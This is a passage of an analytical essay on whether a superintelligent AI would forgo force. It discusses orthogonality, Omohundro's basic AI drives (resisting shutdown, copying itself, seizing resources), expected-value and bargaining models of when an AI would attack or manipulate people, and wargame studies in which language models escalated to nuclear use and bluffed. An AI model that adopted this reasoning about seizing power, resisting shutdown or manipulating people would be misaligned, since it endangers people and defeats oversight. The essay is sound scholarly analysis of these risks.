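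Several philosophers have doubted that such a mind is likely or even possible. Peter Railton argued that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be closely tied to learning to respond to evidence, so a highly intelligent system would probably acquire both abilities. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon pointed out that people can ask whether their goals are sensible. They argued that a superintelligence should be able to do the same, and to notice that making paperclips is not worth so much.

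Dung replies that these arguments are about abilities, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about motives. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and not care about their conclusions. It might also be able to reconsider its goal of making paperclips but have no reason to, because changing that goal would lead to fewer paperclips.

One objection is that people do change their deepest goals. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That seems doubtful, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. His other answer, that AI systems may get their goals differently from people, is more convincing.

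The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig went further in "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020), arguing that an agent with general intelligence keeps revising its understanding of the world and itself, and that its final goals will change along with that understanding. If he is right, nobody can safely assume that an AI built to make paperclips will keep that goal, or that its new goals will be peaceful.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, identified three premises that together seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. The first, moral realism, is that there are objective moral truths. The second is that a superintelligence could know them. The third, moral internalism, is that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it.

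In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

He argues that the premises offer no protection even if they are true. A professor might teach ethics brilliantly but feel no urge to behave well. A strict internalist would say that this professor uses moral words without making genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence said "killing is wrong" and then killed everyone, the internalist would conclude only that its moral judgement had not been sincere.

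Dung also finds some support for orthogonality in how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to increase a numerical reward that its developers define, and can become very good at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have gone round in circles collecting points instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the wide range of skills a superintelligence needs. The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone cannot rule out bad goals, but it doesn't establish how likely they are.

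A superintelligence that cared about morality might still use violence. Most moral theories allow force in defence of innocent people, so a good superintelligence with an army would have had a strong reason to fight the killers in Rwanda in 1994. Anyone arguing from morality to the futility claim would have to show that strict pacifism is correct, or that a superintelligence would always have a gentler way to stop such people.

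### When would an AI trade, and when would it take?

Even an AI with a harmless goal might have reasons to use force. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, or "drives", unless their designers deliberately counteract them. For example, nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and most are harder to achieve after somebody switches the system off. Bostrom later called this idea instrumental convergence.

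In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Steve Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. He said that unless its designers are very careful, it will resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. It could do all this without hating people, because it can't win games while it is off.

Trade is also a way to get resources. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that if others have resources, rational agents will be motivated to get them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". An AI's choice among these would depend on the likely results of each.

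Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, compares what an AI can expect from cooperation with what it can expect from aggression, which might succeed or fail. Suppose cooperation is worth C to the AI, a successful attack S, and a failed attack F. If the attack would succeed with probability p, the AI does better to attack when

pS + (1 − p)F > C.

If success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 20, attacking has a higher expected value than cooperating when the chance of success is above 20%. If people offer the AI a better life, so that cooperation is worth 80, the chance of success must be above 80%. An AI that isn't sure it would win may therefore be much less dangerous than one that is. People can make it safer by making cooperation worth more to it and by making their promises credible.

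The danger also depends on how much the AI wants. Suppose a single data centre would fully satisfy it, and there is a 95% chance that people will let it keep one. Conquering the world would give it nothing else it valued, so it should attack only if it was more than 95% sure of winning. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, however, would always have a use for more resources. Shulman suggests that if people can't make AI reliably safe, they could at least build systems whose demands are easy to satisfy.

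Intelligence has no fixed effect in this calculation. It might help the AI find profitable trades, which raises C, or plan a better attack, which raises p. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways intelligence might make an AI kinder. The AI might find kindness useful, have a lasting kind disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman thought each was insufficient or unlikely unless people designed the AI with kindness in mind. For instance, an AI that was kind only because it was useful could stop once it no longer needed anyone's help.

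### When only one side can be hurt

The futility argument is about rivals who can devastate each other. If people had no way to hurt a superintelligence, it could accept the argument as it applies to nuclear states and still have nothing to fear from attacking people.

The table applies the bargaining model to an AI and humanity dividing resources worth 1. It uses invented figures to show which settlements both would prefer to war as one side becomes stronger.

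| AI's chance of winning | What war would cost the AI | Least the AI would accept | Most that people could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.011 |

In the last row, a peaceful settlement still exists, but people keep barely 1% of the resources. Even that may be optimistic, because peace could also reduce the AI's payoff. If negotiating with people and watching over them reduced it by 0.02, peace would be worth only 0.98 to the AI even if people surrendered everything. War would be worth 0.989, so the AI would prefer war. This is why Goldstein restricts his use of the model to AI with roughly human-level power.

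The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues against expecting an indifferent AI to leave people alone merely because it would have no reason to go out of its way to kill them. A builder who pours concrete over an ant-hill has nothing against the ants and only wants the site. Similarly, an AI that wanted energy and raw materials would find people living where those resources are.

The essay is partly a reply to "We Don't Trade With Ants", in which the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that ants could be useful to us, for example by cleaning pipes or looking for leaks, if we could talk to them. An AI could talk to people, so it might prefer to employ them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* likewise points to mutualism, in which different species benefit each other, often without either being a threat. People depend on their gut bacteria and aren't hostile to them,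 but they still take antibiotics when they need to, and the bacteria can't influence that decision.

Totschnig argued in "The Problem of Superintelligence: Political, Not Technological" (2019) that the real task will be to live peacefully with other intelligent agents when each side is vulnerable to the other. He thought that trying to control a superintelligence might provoke the disaster it was meant to prevent. Mutual vulnerability is plausible while AI still needs people to run power stations and make chips. It becomes less plausible if AI can do that work itself, because then only people are vulnerable.

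If several superintelligences existed, they might still be able to hurt one another. They would then have much the same reasons as nuclear states to avoid war among themselves, but those reasons would not necessarily lead them to spare anyone else.

### War between near equals

Goldstein considers an earlier stage, when AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, can plan strategically, and are about as powerful as people. He thinks war is fairly likely at that stage, even though both sides would do better to strike a deal.

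AI systems could fight without having a government of their own. They might begin by going on strike at the companies that use them, pooling money in cryptocurrency, and paying for shared protection. They could also rebel inside an existing country, perhaps one with weak institutions. Goldstein notes that most wars today are civil wars, and thinks AI systems that people treat as slaves would have a strong reason to start one.

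Humans and AI might disagree about who would win a war between them. It is hard to predict how an AI would fight from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Biological weapons wouldn't harm software, and AI might fight over control of the internet instead of land. Both sides could find the outcome hard to predict and still agree on the odds, but Goldstein expects them to reason so differently that they often won't. Many people may also assume that AI will always be docile, so their leaders could see no need to bargain.

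The balance of power would also keep shifting, which could tempt people to attack before AI became stronger. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may learn to improve themselves. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps are especially dangerous, because gradual shifts leave more room to renegotiate. Researchers disagree about how sudden the jumps are, since some disappear when a test gives partial credit, but Goldstein's argument requires only that AI improve rapidly.

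Some of the likely disputes between people and AI would be about power, and a compromise in these would change what each side can get next time. An AI that accepts an off-switch is less able to resist the next demand, while one that is allowed to improve itself a little becomes stronger and can ask for more.

A war, once started, might be hard to limit. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. The AI's result is listed first.

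| | People fight a limited war | People fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| AI fights a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

With these values, the AI should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that people will too. Human enemies often form such expectations without talking, by relying on what Schelling called focal points. These are obvious places to stop, such as a coastline, a border, or the difference between conventional and nuclear weapons. They work best when they apply to both sides. An army may spare the enemy's civilians partly because it wants its own spared.

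AI may have no civilians, cities or borders. Its data centres may be inside human cities, so people might have trouble attacking it without killing other people. Even retaliating in kind would be difficult for either side, because the other may have nothing equivalent to what was lost.

Goldstein proposes a remedy for each problem:

- **Disagreement about strength.** Researchers could measure AI's military abilities better, learn to interpret how it works, run war games, and design it to weigh evidence as people do.
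- **Shifts in power.** Governments could limit how fast AI improves and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems.
- **Missing focal points.** People could separate military from civilian AI and give some systems bodies, or even a territory such as Antarctica. They could also publish a price list, an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, that matched each human city with a particular data centre.

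He would also promote trade with AI and let it either govern itself democratically or take part in our democracy, because democracies have very rarely fought each other. That pattern may not hold for AI. One common explanation for it is that voters don't want to die in a war, but an AI that can restore itself from a copy has less to fear.

Some of these proposals conflict. Giving AI its own territory might make a war easier to limit, but it would also give AI a base to fight from. Goldstein also suggests building AI systems that think in different ways and are loyal to different countries, so that they have trouble acting together. Limiting AI's growth seems the most important remedy, because the others assume that the two sides stay roughly equal, but it would work largely by preventing anyone from building a superintelligence.

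### Giving AI something to lose

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein developed the idea of trade in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024). By default, they argued, people and AI systems with conflicting goals would each have reason to disable the other first. Promising to treat AI well would change little, because neither side could trust the other to keep its promises. They proposed letting AI systems own property, make contracts and go to court. Both sides could then begin with small trades, which would gradually give each more to lose from a war.

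Suppose trade is worth 5 units a year to an AI, and it values each year's gains 95% as much as the previous year's. All its trade from now on is worth 100 units today. If it could get 60 by robbing everyone and ending trade for good, it would do better to keep trading. But if it became so capable that trade with people was worth only 2 units a year, the total would fall to 40, and it would gain more from robbery.

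A party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one, because each can specialise. That makes trade better than no contact with the weaker party, but not necessarily better than robbing it. Legal rights are therefore most promising for the period Goldstein studies, when people could still enforce them.

Elias Carayannis and John Draper were more concerned about the world a superintelligence would arrive in. In a 2022 article in *AI & Society*, they argued that if war was still normal, a state might use the superintelligence to fight for global domination, or the superintelligence might fight for domination on its own behalf. They proposed a universal peace treaty that would end existing wars and commit governments not to start new ones.

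A treaty could help with the first danger if governments kept it. But Germany, Italy and Japan all signed the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact, which renounced war, and all three were at war with most of the other signatories by the end of 1941. A treaty would help less against a superintelligence that wanted power for itself. At most, it might give the superintelligence better examples to learn from.

### Winning without violence

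A superintelligence might get everything it wanted without hurting anyone. If it was very persuasive, it could convince officials to give it control of power stations and laboratories. It could also become rich enough to outbid everyone else. If companies run by AI owned 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while all other wealth grew by 2%, they would own about 57% after 30 years.

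AI might outbid people for land and energy if their work no longer earned much, without anyone breaking a law or firing a shot. If a landlord sold a farm to an AI and the family living there refused to leave, the police would eventually force them out, so the AI would be relying on force even though it used none itself.

People lose nothing when good arguments change their minds. But a superintelligence might learn which fears and flattery work on each person, and use them to get people to agree to things they would reject if they understood what it was doing. It would then have no need for violence, because nobody would think of resisting.

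This would be far better than a war that killed billions, and under a kind superintelligence people might be happy with it. But according to the futility argument, nobody would use force because nobody could gain lasting safety from it. In this case, one party would have gained that safety, and everyone else would depend on its goodwill.

Even Gawdat's benevolent AI would restrict people. In an interview for The Diary of a CEO, he told the host, Steven Bartlett, that the AI would not allow him to keep flying between London and California. Bartlett might come to agree that the flights were wasteful. If he didn't, the AI could make sure no airline sold him a ticket.

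## What do present AI systems do when they command forces in simulations?

Researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in charge of imaginary countries and recorded what the models do. There is no superintelligence to test, so these games are the most direct evidence so far on whether more capable AI systems avoid violence.

### Early experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) simulated a world of eight countries. In each game, one model played all eight. On each turn a country could send messages, build trade links or withdraw troops. According to Discover, it could also buy weapons, launch a cyberattack, invade a neighbour or use nuclear weapons. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. They used three scenarios, one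 of which began with no conflict.

All five models escalated to some extent. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most prone to severe actions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a two-round wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the results depended on which model the researchers used and how they instructed it. Asking a model to write out a team's discussion before stating the team's decisions changed how aggressive the model was. Models given descriptions of the players' backgrounds and preferences did not behave as such people would.

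In a later paper, Kenneth Payne summarises this experiment as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people, but Lamparth and colleagues' own account is more mixed.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used much newer models for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

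The two countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads, a small army and a young president who worries about looking weak. Beta has 347 warheads, a much larger army and an unpredictable premier.

On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and another returned all forces to where they had started. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. Nine ranged from nuclear warnings through limited nuclear strikes to a final threat, and the last was a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Before choosing, each model had to assess its opponent, predict the opponent's next move and announce what it intended to do, though it could then do something else.

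In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher. In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without either going beyond a nuclear warning. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, which probably overstates it a little, because two of the higher options are threats against cities and the simulation sometimes raised a nuclear action by one to three steps to imitate an accident. The announcement from King's College London instead gives 95% for nuclear threats. The figures match because both sides also made some nuclear signal in 95% of games.

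The models launched three full-scale nuclear attacks. Gemini launched one deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides had been told that the enemy was about to strike. GPT-5.2 launched the other two by accident, after choosing a lower level of attack. Claude never launched one, though it escalated to threatening cities in 64% of its games.

In more than 650 choices, no model used any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which models did 45 times. Models sometimes fought less fiercely when they were losing.

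Nuclear weapons also rarely made an opponent back down. After a nuclear warning or something stronger, the other side reduced its level of force 25% of the time. After a limited strike or something stronger, it did so 18% of the time (14% in an appendix to the paper). Real governments' nuclear threats have often failed to win concessions too.

### Bluffs and accidents

At low levels of force, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once it moved to the middle of the scale of force, it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. Its opponents could see this record on every turn but did not adjust to it.

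Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. It wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait", which is close to Schelling's idea that a reckless negotiator can gain an advantage. But the approach worked poorly, and Gemini won only four of its 12 games against the other models.

GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), while Claude made 34. GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats. In one game, Claude described GPT-5.2 in a written assessment as a systematic bluffer and kept advancing.

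These written reasons may not have produced the choices. Payne made each model write its assessment before acting, so that it could not simply be an excuse added afterwards. He acknowledges that this doesn't settle the matter, since GPT-5.2 often wrote that its position was deteriorating and then did very little about it.

The simulated accidents are the part of the study most relevant to accidental war. They happened in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

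### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. Only the last two rows of the table include games in which a model played itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
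| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached a limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Actions that matched its announcements | 72% | 75% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons closer to the front in games without one. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening the enemy's cities, and it reached at least the level of a limited nuclear strike in every game.

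In one of these games, GPT-5.2 played against Gemini and was told that defeat would mean the end of its government. It held back for 18 turns and fell behind. On the 19th of 20 turns, it ordered several nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into an attack on cities. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional weapons.

This result is striking, but it comes from only 12 games. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses had fallen at random, there would be only about a 3% chance that all four games without a deadline would be losses. But the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In another, they were reminded of the taboo on nuclear weapons, then told that all options must be considered.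 Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, but he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds even when told that survival required striking first, as long as nothing enforced the deadline.

A deadline also removes the main reason not to use nuclear weapons, which is the threat of retaliation. If the game ends on turn 20, a country attacked on that turn cannot strike back. Real governments never get a last turn like that, and states keep second-strike forces so that they can retaliate even after a nuclear attack.

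### How much do the rules explain?

The scoring favoured escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won at once. Nuclear war counted as a disaster for both sides only if both chose a full-scale attack on the same turn. A model that made a concession lost territory and got nothing in return, so the models may have made no concessions simply because they were responding sensibly to the rules.

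The scoring also makes the game a poor test of whether models would avoid a wasteful war. Payne describes territory as a stand-in for any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. No settlement can benefit both sides in such a contest, so the game couldn't show whether the models would find a mutually beneficial one.

Payne answers the charge that he steered the models by pointing out that they behaved very differently under the same instructions. Each model also played both countries and behaved much the same on either side. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it doesn't show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded peace.

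Other simulations have found more restraint. An article in War on the Rocks describes a simulated border dispute between two nuclear-armed states in which the players chose their own aims. The work of Rivera and Payne had led to an expectation of escalation, but the crisis ended without a war. The players also avoided war when the simulation was repeated with new tactical nuclear weapons on one side.

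RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, describes hundreds of simulated wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. When nuclear weapons appeared, their use was usually limited, and the wars most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Keay required his model to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly, which may have made it more careful. He names no models and gives no figures, so his results are hard to compare with Payne's.

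The format of a war game may affect how it ends, even when people play it. A 2021 study, mentioned in a Stanford HAI policy brief, found that games with a lot of computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use.

### Imitation and imaginary stakes

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both use war games to study nuclear escalation, were not surprised that the models escalated. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they point out that language models learn from published writing, and that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts seldom reach the models.

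This explanation seems plausible, though nobody has tested it by training a model on different books. If it is right, the models were repeating what people have written about force and had not worked out whether force is useful. Panda and Reddie conclude that researchers can learn about language models from such games, but very little about how human leaders would behave. Payne largely agrees that the games are about language models, since he calls his subject machine psychology, but he hopes they can help test theories about human crises once researchers know where models and people differ.

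The models also had nothing real to lose. People destroy cities in computer games without hesitation, and it would be unfair to infer that they would do so in real life. In Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that models may not understand the stakes as people do. Payne considers a similar explanation in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), where he says that the models expressed little horror at the prospect of nuclear war, even after reminders of how devastating it would be.

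In *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, skyresearch, an anonymous and rather hostile critic, rightly points out that Payne had no human players, so his study can't show that people would have been more reluctant in the same game. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison with experts is better evidence on that question, but it used older models.

### Would anyone put AI in command?

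Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that Payne's games, whose results he doesn't dispute, have little to do with real decisions, because no political leader would hand over the most important choice of his life. American law calls for a person to take part in nuclear decisions, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have authority to launch nuclear weapons. Singer adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese armed forces found none about nuclear decisions. He is more worried that AI will fuel arms races, mislead leaders and guide missiles that leave those leaders only minutes to respond.

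Payne agrees that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles. But he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve. Rivera and colleagues had warned that officials who rely on such advice might approve it with little thought, leaving the AI effectively in charge. Singer thinks leaders are too sure of themselves to let that happen. He is probably right about the decision to launch, but less clearly so about the many smaller decisions that lead up to it.

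### Seeing the danger and going ahead

These games are relevant to whether a more intelligent system would give up force, even if no government ever follows an AI's advice. The models often described the danger accurately. In one game between two copies of Claude, one copy wrote that both sides were caught in a dangerous spiral and that going further risked catastrophe. It then ordered several nuclear strikes, on the grounds that backing down would encourage its rivals. In another game, GPT-5.2 was losing on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then made a limited nuclear strike and won.

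In these games, a model could explain why escalation was dangerous and still escalate when its instructions gave it something to protect. This is the gap between step 7 of the futility argument, in which a superintelligence sees the limits of force, and step 8, in which it acts on what it sees. So far, this behavior counts against the idea that restraint comes automatically with capability.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 avoided escalation until it faced certain defeat because companies train models to give answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. He can't prove it, because OpenAI doesn't publish enough about the model's training. But he had seen a similar pattern in an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions by older models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them, while Google's exploited anyone who cooperated. If habits like these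 last from one generation to the next, the company that trains a model may affect its behaviour more than the model's intelligence does.

None of this shows what a superintelligence would do. The three models in Payne's study came from different companies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capability, and all three were far from superhuman at strategy. A system that understood war much better might not copy the strategists in its training data, and it might pursue very different goals from those in its instructions. A more useful experiment would give weaker and stronger models from the same company a dispute with no final turn and a possible settlement that would benefit both sides, then count how often each model found that settlement.

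## Could AI make coercion unnecessary, or make it permanent?

In Payne's war games, one country could gain only what the other lost. Advanced AI might change that in the real world, by creating so much wealth that nobody needs to fight over it or by making treaties easy to check. But AI might also give a ruler forces that never disobey him, which could let him stay in power indefinitely through threats.

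### Enough for everyone

The American engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that the prospect of vast new wealth would weaken the motive to fight. While resources are fixed, one country can gain only at another's expense. If AI could multiply total resources by 1,000, both could become far richer, and a country that tried to grab nearly everything would put that gain at risk. Drexler calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone is better off and almost nobody is worse off.

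A smaller increase can illustrate this. Suppose two countries each have resources worth 1, and AI could raise the total a hundredfold, from 2 to 200. They can share it equally or fight over it. Fighting destroys nothing, but the loser keeps very little. Suppose each tenfold increase in wealth matters equally to them, so going from 1 to 10 is as good as going from 10 to 100.

| | Equal share | Winner gets | Loser keeps | Fighting is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above |
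|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's total | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 78% |
| Hundredfold total | 100 | 199.9 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Hundredfold total, richer loser | 100 | 190 | 10 | 78% |

A government with an 80% chance of winning would fight over today's total. But it would accept an equal share of the larger total, because winning would only double what it could have without fighting, and losing would leave it with almost nothing.

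The last row shows a weakness in the argument. If the loser also ends up a hundred times richer than today's loser, the larger total makes no difference. Drexler recognises the problem. On this scale, going from $100 million to $200 million a year is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, but he thinks most people would care far more about the second increase. That seems right for a family's spending, but less obviously so for a government, which can always find a use for more power.

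He also assumes that leaders will see the wealth coming and face something like a single choice about it. If it arrives a few percent at a time, their disputes each year may look much like today's.

Jens Jørund Tyssedal, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, denies in *The Mirage of Abundance* that AI can end scarcity. Some goods are what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional. Tyssedal describes these in *What is a positional good?* (2025) as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least for some time and unless quality falls. Nobody can produce more Old Masters, for example. Other positional goods, such as status symbols, lose their value when more people have them.

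When more people want such a good than can have it, it may become crowded, as a quiet beach does once it becomes popular. Otherwise its price may rise, or people may have to work harder to qualify for it, as when employers ask for more and more degrees for senior jobs. Tyssedal notes that much of this effort is wasted, because the number of senior jobs stays the same.

Economists expect AI to make this kind of competition more important. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) predicts that land will probably become more valuable as the economy grows, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people whose needs are met will pursue status instead. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), everyone could consume a great deal while a few owners kept most of the access to whatever was still scarce.

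Tyssedal's objection shows that conflicts of interest would persist despite abundance, but not that wars would, since people compete for houses and senior jobs every day without killing each other. The worrying cases are the positional goods that states do fight over, such as holy places and military supremacy. Only one country can be the strongest, however rich the others become. Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others would remain a problem.

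### Inspectors that keep secrets

States also arm because they can't tell what their rivals are doing. Rendall and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence could help monitor arms control agreements. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that ordinary inspections could work for AI, partly because inspectors would have to see valuable secrets. A machine might be able to look at the secrets and report only whether a state had broken the treaty.

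In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test of this kind for nuclear warheads, which would show that two warheads match without revealing their design. Neutrons pass through each warhead to a set of detectors. Beforehand, the owner secretly gives each detector a starting count, so that with a genuine warhead every detector will finish at the same total, say 1,000. A detector that should receive 300 neutrons starts at 700. With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees only a row of 1,000s and learns nothing about its design, but a dummy would make some of the totals wrong.

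The owner might try to prepare special detectors for a dummy warhead, so the inspector chooses at random which detectors go with which warhead. An owner who cheats then has a 50% chance of passing one round and about a 0.1% chance of passing ten.

An AI inspector could do something similar with a laboratory's records or a data centre's logs, and both sides could then delete the inspector. But both sides would have to trust the same machine. The inspected country will worry that it secretly sends information to the other country, and the other country will worry that its hosts have tampered with it. Programs that can read each other's code might solve this, but nobody can yet read an advanced AI system that well.

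An inspector also has to find a violation before it is complete. If a secret weapons project takes a year and the inspector has a 20% chance of finding it each month, the chance of finding it in time is 93%. If AI shortens the project to two months, the chance falls to 36%. Better monitoring therefore helps only if it improves faster than cheating does.

Even then, somebody has to act on the discovery. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" In 1992 inspectors caught North Korea misreporting its plutonium, and in 2006 it tested a bomb anyway. AI could make it much harder to cheat in secret, but stopping a government willing to cheat openly would still take some kind of pressure.

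### Pressure on the way to peace

Drexler accepts that some pressure will be necessary. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) he imagines two great powers that can each seek either domination or a stable peace based on defence. The table gives his values for one of the powers.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 95 | −100 |
| State seeks domination | 100 | Anywhere from −100 to 100 |

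He thinks that well-informed states that trust each other enough would cooperate. If his numbers are taken literally, though, a state still gains by cheating, because dominating a cooperative rival is worth 100 and cooperating with it only 95. Monitoring could remove that incentive. If a rival that detects a bid for domination makes its own bid, and the resulting race is worth 0 on average, cheating is the better choice only when the chance of detection is below 5%.

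Inspectors could easily meet that standard, but it assumes that domination is worth hardly more than cooperation. If a government valued supremacy at 200, the chance of detection would have to be above about 53%. Drexler admits that his figures may leave out the pleasure of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land.

Drexler expects governments to resist even a deal that would benefit them. They may not realise that defence could work, their armed forces may be accustomed to planning for victory, and they may suspect a trick. A government that sees the opportunity first should therefore press its rival to accept. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. A threat is a promise of punishment that the threatener might not want to carry out, while a warning describes what would happen anyway, such as the danger to both countries if an AI arms race continues.

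Drexler thinks that if a rival refuses a settlement it knows would make it safer, the other state may reasonably suspect hostile intentions and arm itself more heavily. The rival would probably see this as compellence, which has a poor record. But the settlement Drexler proposes would at least make the rival safer, whereas most compellence requires the target to give something up.

Under his proposal, military competition would continue, but the same companies and armed forces would build defensive weapons and systems for checking that treaties are kept. This follows Robert Jervis's 1978 argument that states have least to fear from each other when defence is easier than attack and each can see that the other's weapons are defensive. An interceptor, for example, uses force against a missile without threatening anyone's city.

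The most doubtful assumption is that such defences can be built. Drexler claims that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything". His example is AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere to stop anyone from causing a pandemic. Nobody has shown that this would work, and he acknowledges that it sounds dystopian. It would also require much of the stronger policing that Bostrom proposed.

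### Persuasion in place of threats

A government that could persuade its opponents would not need to threaten them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed people's attitudes more than ordinary people or elite competitive debaters did. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations aimed at persuading people in their careers.

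The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 7.5). The researchers also compared how well AI and canvassers persuaded people to give real money to charity. They asked those people to rate their conversation partner on possible reasons for giving, such as emotional appeal and fear of later regret.

The gap in attitude change is large, but the conversations took place in text, which may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage. The people they tried to persuade had also agreed to take part and had little at stake, so persuading a stranger to give to charity is very different from persuading a hostile government to give up a province.

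How AI persuades people also matters. In experiments with about 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and instructions that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025).

Being misled is better than being bombed, but victims of coercion at least know what someone is demanding of them, so they can warn others and plan to resist. Victims of manipulation may notice nothing. One way to tell manipulation from honest persuasion is to ask whether the method would still work if the speaker explained it openly. A good argument would, but flattery aimed at someone's insecurities probably would not.

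Persuasion can also cause violence. David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated in 2014 that one radio station's broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the Rwandan genocide. A more persuasive AI could help mediators end wars, but it could also help governments recruit fighters.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

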